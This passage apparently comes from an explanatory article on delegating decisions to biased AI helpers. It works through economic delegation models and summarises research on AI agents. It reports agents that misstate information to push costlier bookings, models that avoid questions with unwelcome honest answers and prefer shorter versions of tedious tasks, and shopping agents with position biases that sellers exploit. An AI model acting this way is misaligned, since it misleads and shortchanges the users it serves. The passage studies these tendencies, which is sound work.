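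Dessein also finds cases where the asker should give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose a friend of the traveller likes rooms that cost $30 more than necessary. The greedier agent's ideal is only $30 above the friend's, so one message from the agent gives the friend some information. If the friend then books, the traveller's loss is 0.066, which is lower than if the traveller guessed or let the agent book.

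According to Dessein, keeping a veto usually makes the asker worse off unless the asker's and agent's preferences conflict extremely. In the off-switch game, Alice's veto was valuable because she knew whether she would like the hotel. Here the traveller knows less than the agent, and an agent who expects a veto has reason to propose whatever the traveller will accept.

A neutral mediator can help a little with the greedier agent. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) show in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the best way for a mediator to pass on a helper's report involves deliberately adding noise. If the room costs less than about $127, the mediator suggests $160. If it costs more, the mediator usually suggests $213, but 13 per cent of the time suggests $160.

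Without the noise, the traveller would take the low suggestion to mean a very cheap room and pay about $113, so an agent with a $120 room would claim that it cost more. With the noise, the traveller's best guess after the low suggestion is $160, so the agent is willing to admit that the room is cheap. The traveller's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070. Several rounds of conversation can also convey some information at this bias, but not as much.

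People don't always behave as these models predict. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that people in laboratory versions of the game revealed more than predicted. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found in 2013 that people gave up expected earnings to keep control of a decision. That may be reasonable, since some travellers enjoy choosing their own hotel.

### Limiting the helper's options

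The asker can also let the helper decide but limit the options. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* began the study of this remedy. Since the agent always wants to spend too much, the traveller can set a maximum price and leave the rest to the agent.

The best maximum in this model is 1 − b, which is $280 for the first agent and $240 for the greedier one. The greedier agent reaches the limit whenever the room costs more than $180. In those cases the price is between $180 and $300, and $240 is the middle of that range, so the limit is right on average. The loss becomes

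b² − (4/3)b³

which is 0.0087 for the first agent and 0.054 for the second. So the traveller should keep the decision from the greedier agent only if the alternative is giving them complete freedom. With a limit of $240, letting this agent book is better than guessing. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other rule for turning the agent's reports into bookings does better on average, even one that uses chance. Once b reaches 1/2, the best rule ignores the agent and always books at $200.

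Limits also restrict helpers who don't need them. The economist Mark Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, describes this as the drawback of limiting an agent whose tastes the asker doesn't know. Without a limit, an unbiased agent would book the right room every time, but a limit of $240 would produce an average loss of 0.009. That loss may be reasonable if the traveller can't tell which kind of agent they have.

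### When the asker has the information

With a taste question, the roles are reversed. Suppose the traveller knows how much they want to spend on a room, somewhere between $100 and $300, and the agent has to book one. The agent still wants the traveller to spend $20 more than the traveller would like.

Now the traveller has reason to exaggerate. If the agent believes the traveller, someone who wants a $200 room should ask for one at $180. An agent who expects this will take $180 to mean $200 and book a room at $220, so the traveller should ask for something even cheaper. If an AI system keeps recommending famous sights, people may likewise write "absolutely no tourist attractions" when they wouldn't mind one or two.

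Again, only a coarse message is believable. The traveller can say whether they want to spend more or less than $240. If they say "less", the agent assumes they want to spend $170 and books at $190, and if they say "more", it assumes $270 and books at $290. The vagueness accounts for 0.031 of the traveller's loss, and the agent's extra $20 adds 0.010, for a total of 0.041.

| Bias | Agent knows the fact and books | Traveller knows the taste, agent books after one message |
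|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.173 |

When the bias is zero, neither side has a reason to mislead the other, and both losses are zero. Schemes that use copies of the asker assume zero bias. But a helper that almost shares the asker's values may be much worse at taste questions than at fact questions. With a bias of 0.01, the agent wants the traveller to spend only $2 more. An agent who knows the fact is off by $2, but one who has to learn the traveller's taste from a single message is typically off by about $12.

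This gap comes from the exaggeration rather than from the agent's tastes. Goltsman and colleagues point out that if the informed side could commit to telling the truth, it would lose only b². A traveller who could make that commitment would lose 0.010 instead of 0.041. The traveller might come close to such a commitment by giving the agent a record made for another purpose, such as a diary of earlier trips.

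A traveller who can give a helper orders doesn't need to persuade it. A helper told to "book a room at $200" can't add $20 and still follow the instruction. But this works only when the traveller can turn a preference into an instruction that someone can check. A helper told to find "somewhere peaceful" has to interpret the request, and may do so in its own favour.

### When the helper's values are uncertain

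The traveller in this model knows the agent's bias exactly, but people rarely know that much about an AI system. Knowing the average bias isn't enough to decide whether to delegate, because the loss depends on the square of the actual bias. If b is certainly 0.25, letting the agent book gives a loss of 0.0625, which is better than guessing. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the average is the same but the expected loss is 0.125, which is worse than guessing.

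Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study delegation to an AI system when the asker is uncertain about both its values and its beliefs. They compare how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the asker's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it can access.

They first consider an asker who would let the helper make any decision whatever. If the two have the same values, this requires what philosophers call *total trust*:

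E[X | the helper expects at least t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, such as the payoff of an option, and the average uses the asker's own beliefs. Whenever the asker learns that the helper expects at least *t*, the asker must then expect at least *t* too. The requirement is stricter if their values may differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that an asker who learned the helper's beliefs and values would have to agree with its preferences between all possible actions. The proof assumes a rich enough set of actions and a helper that is certain of its own beliefs and values.

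Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less agreement. Suppose the asker will have to accept or refuse a bet on rain and thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The helper always says either 60 or 40 per cent. The asker believes these forecasts are far too cautious, and that it always rains after "60" and never after "40". The asker should let the helper decide, because at any odds the helper does at least as well as the asker would alone. They would still disagree about some bets. After "60", the asker would accept a bet that is worthwhile only if rain is at least 90 per cent likely, and the helper would refuse it.

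For decisions that lie between these extremes, Herrmann and colleagues propose a score. They consider gambles that someone can accept or refuse, and count two things:

- The *loss* is the average size of the payoffs that the decision maker gets wrong, by accepting a gamble that loses or refusing one that would have won.
- The *gain* is the average size of the payoffs from winning gambles that the decision maker accepts.

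If the asker and the helper face the same gambles, the asker should delegate when the helper's expected loss is no larger than their own. If the helper faces different gambles because it has access to different options, the asker should compare expected loss minus expected gain for each, and delegate when the helper's result is no higher than their own.

In one example, the asker can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. The helper can first rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to the helper than to the asker, with equal probability.

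| Who decides | Asker's average payoff |
|---|---|
| The asker, who always opens the box | 2.00 |
| A helper with the asker's values | 2.33 |
| The helper in the example | 1.92 |

The asker should therefore keep this decision, because the helper's different values do more harm than its extra information does good. A smaller difference might do no harm. If the helper valued opening the box at up to 1 more or less than the asker does, it would make the same choices as a helper with the asker's values.

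A helper's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can matter more than its accuracy or values. In another example, the asker has access to three kinds of box, and the helper has access to those and two better ones. Both have the same beliefs and values, but the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9 when the helper chooses. The helper could charge a fee of up to about 1.2 and still be worth using. A travel agent with access to private discounts is a similar case. Herrmann and colleagues add that even a helper trying to harm the asker would be worth using if its worst option were better for the asker than the asker's own best one. They also note that reach can do damage by giving a helper access to much worse options.

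The score is flawed when the asker and helper face different gambles, because it penalises the helper for sensibly refusing a bad bet that would have happened to win. Suppose the asker has no gambles available, so its score is 0. Half the time, the helper finds a sure gain of 0.5 and takes it. The other half, it finds a gamble that pays −10, 2 or 3 with equal probability and refuses it. The asker would gain 0.25 on average by delegating, but the helper's score is 0.58, so under the rule the asker should not delegate. Comparing average payoffs would avoid this problem.

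The theory also assumes that the asker and the helper both maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, particularly of AI systems built from neural networks. The asker also needs probabilities for what the helper wants, and one way to estimate them is to delegate repeatedly and track the results. This could work for restaurant bookings, but Herrmann and colleagues note that it suits high-stakes decisions less well.

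### What AI models choose to work on

An AI model may have tendencies of its own, even though it doesn't earn commission. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers by offering each a choice between two tasks and then having it do the one it chose. They use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

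In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the 200 questions came from the website Quora, and the researchers sorted them into types. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. Requests to explain concepts and to solve practical problems ranked much higher. Nearly every model ranked both of these below questions that the researchers had written to match what models produce when free to write about anything. The gap between the most and least popular types was usually large enough that a model would pick a question of the more popular type 97 per cent of the time.

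Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker probably wouldn't welcome. In the researchers' statistical model, this feature cut the chance of choosing a question over an otherwise similar one from 50 to about 14 per cent. Many taste and mixed questions are kinds that models avoided. "Where should I go on vacation?" is a request for a recommendation, and "Which drawbacks of Bali are worth mentioning?" may have an unwelcome answer for someone who has dreamed of Bali for years.

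In another experiment, models chose between shorter and longer versions of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. A helper with this tendency might read 20 hotel reviews when the traveller would have wanted it to read 200.

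These results don't show that models answer unpopular questions badly. People who ask an AI system for a recommendation don't usually offer it a different question to answer instead. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' work by using the models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. The preferences may also come from features that happen to go with a type of question, and the researchers had no human comparison group. The tendencies would matter more for a lead agent that decides which parts of a task to pursue, since it could spend most of its effort explaining Bali's climate and little on whether the traveller would like it.

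A second opinion from another model may not help much, because the models largely agreed. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the question types was 0.79. The models agreed less about work tasks from different industries, where correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6.

Many models also favoured the option in a particular position, first or second, regardless of what it was. Wang and colleagues call this bias strong if a model has at least a 76 per cent chance of choosing the option in that position when both are equally attractive. Leaving out the models with a strong bias reduced one analysis from 20 models to 14.

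A bias of that size could change which destination the helper picks. For the sunbather, Bali is better than Alaska by 0.10. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a consistency of 10, a helper that knew the sunbather's weights would pick Bali 73 per cent of the time. If Alaska were in the favoured position, this would fall to 46 per cent. The traveller can check for this bias by asking again with the order reversed.

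### Shopping and negotiating agents

AI agents that shop for people have similar biases. In 2025, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents had strong position biases, which differed between providers and model versions. They avoided products labelled "sponsored" and favoured those the shop endorsed. They often bought the same few products and ignored others entirely, although shoppers' tastes differ.

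In 2024, Mahammed Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that language models associated global brands with positive qualities more than local ones, and were more likely to suggest luxury gifts for people in richer countries. A model that does this infers the asker's taste from a stereotype. Defaults can have a similar effect, as when an agent accepted the pre-filled travel dates in the iPhone tests.

Stating needs precisely should reduce the influence of an agent's own tendencies. Allouah and colleagues found that newer agents had improved at simple tasks where one product was clearly the best choice, but their position biases remained. This suggests that a traveller who asks for "a quiet room under $200 within ten minutes' walk of the beach" depends less on the agent's tendencies than one who asks for "a nice hotel". But if a dozen rooms meet all the conditions, the agent's biases may still affect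 which one it picks.

Sellers can exploit these biases. In the mock shop, an AI agent working for the seller could raise a product's share of sales considerably by making small changes to its description. In 2025, a team at Microsoft Research led by Gagan Bansal simulated a whole market, with AI agents for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents had a severe bias towards the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

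When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain over consumer goods in 2025, some agents got their users much better deals than others, and some buyers' agents overspent or accepted unreasonable prices. A negotiating agent also has to decide how much to reveal about its user's preferences. The traveller's agent needs to know that the traveller would pay up to $280 for a particular room, but a seller's agent that learned this would have good reason to charge $280.
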